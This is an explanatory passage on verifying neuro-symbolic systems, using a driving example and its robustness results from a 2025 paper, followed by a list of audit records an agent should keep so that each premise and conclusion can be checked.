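Robustness verification asks whether slight changes to an image could alter the result. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, extended it to whole systems of networks and rules. In their driving example, one network detects red lights and cars in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rules require braking if there is a red light or a car in front, and exactly one of the two actions. Braking always satisfies the rules, and accelerating does so only on a clear road, so the probability of satisfying them is

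$$p(\text{brake}) + p(\text{accelerate})\,(1 - p(\text{red light}))\,(1 - p(\text{car in front}))$$

The method replaces each pixel with a small range of values and calculates the range of possible outputs, first from the networks and then from this formula. Suppose the networks' outputs could vary from 0.6 to 0.9 for braking, 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light and 0.1 to 0.2 for a car in front. Putting the lowest and highest values into the formula gives a range from 0.648 to 1.152. The true range is 0.792 to 0.963, because braking and accelerating must add up to 1, so they can't both be at their lowest or highest.

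The calculated range is wider than the true range but always contains it. If its lower end is above 0.5, the system counts as provably robust for that image. Otherwise, the system may still be robust, but the method has not proved it. Accepting a wider range makes the calculation fast, at about 0.09 seconds per driving image.

Manginas and colleagues tested the system on dashcam images, with these results:

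| Largest change to each pixel | Images provably robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary digital image is about 0.004, so the method couldn't prove robustness for any image against a change of even one step per pixel. It did better on sums of handwritten digits, proving 91% of two-digit sums and 77% of five-digit sums robust to changes of 0.001. The researchers expect that tighter calculations and networks trained to be easier to verify would allow proofs for larger changes.

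These proofs assume that the grounding is correct. Manginas and colleagues trained their networks with labels for the symbols, and the object detector was right 97.2% of the time, but the property they verified concerns only whether the outputs obey the rules. A system that fails to detect a red light and accelerates still obeys them, and may continue to do so under small changes to the input. A network that confuses pedestrians with red lights could also pass, if it does so consistently under every such change.

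The researchers kept only frames in which the car was stopped for a red light or another stopped car, or was moving with neither present. The test therefore also left out frames in which the car had stopped only for a pedestrian, like the one in the auditor's log.

### Records that connect a conclusion to its evidence

"Red light, therefore stop" is too short an entry to audit without the image. An agent, meaning a system that chooses and carries out actions over time, should keep enough information for someone to check each premise as well as the reasoning:

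| Record | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| The original image or text, with its time and source | Whether the symbols match what was there |
| The probability of every symbol, before rounding | Whether the network was unsure |
| The rule and the symbols it used | Whether the conclusion follows, and what it depended on |
| The versions of the network and the rules | Whether a rerun gives the same result, and which tests apply |
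| The test results for those symbols, and the test conditions | Whether the error rates cover this kind of scene |
| Any correction by a person, next to the original value | Whether the network or the person supplied the premise |

The log has to include false symbols as well as true ones. When the ambulance drives on, it does so because "pedestrian" was false. A log that listed only the objects the network detected would omit the most important premise.

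The network's probabilities are worth keeping even if the reasoner receives only true or false. A probability of 0.45 for "pedestrian" would suggest that the network nearly detected someone, whereas 0.001 would point to a confident misreading or to the network having learned the wrong meaning for the symbol. For text, the log should keep the original sentence with its logical translation and the result of any check on that translation.

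Agents also draw conclusions from earlier conclusions, so each conclusion needs a link to its premises. Suppose the household robot that mistook a radio for a book later records that the book is on the shelf. If someone corrects the "book" symbol, the links show that the entry about the shelf has lost its support. Without them, the robot might remove the false premise but keep that entry.
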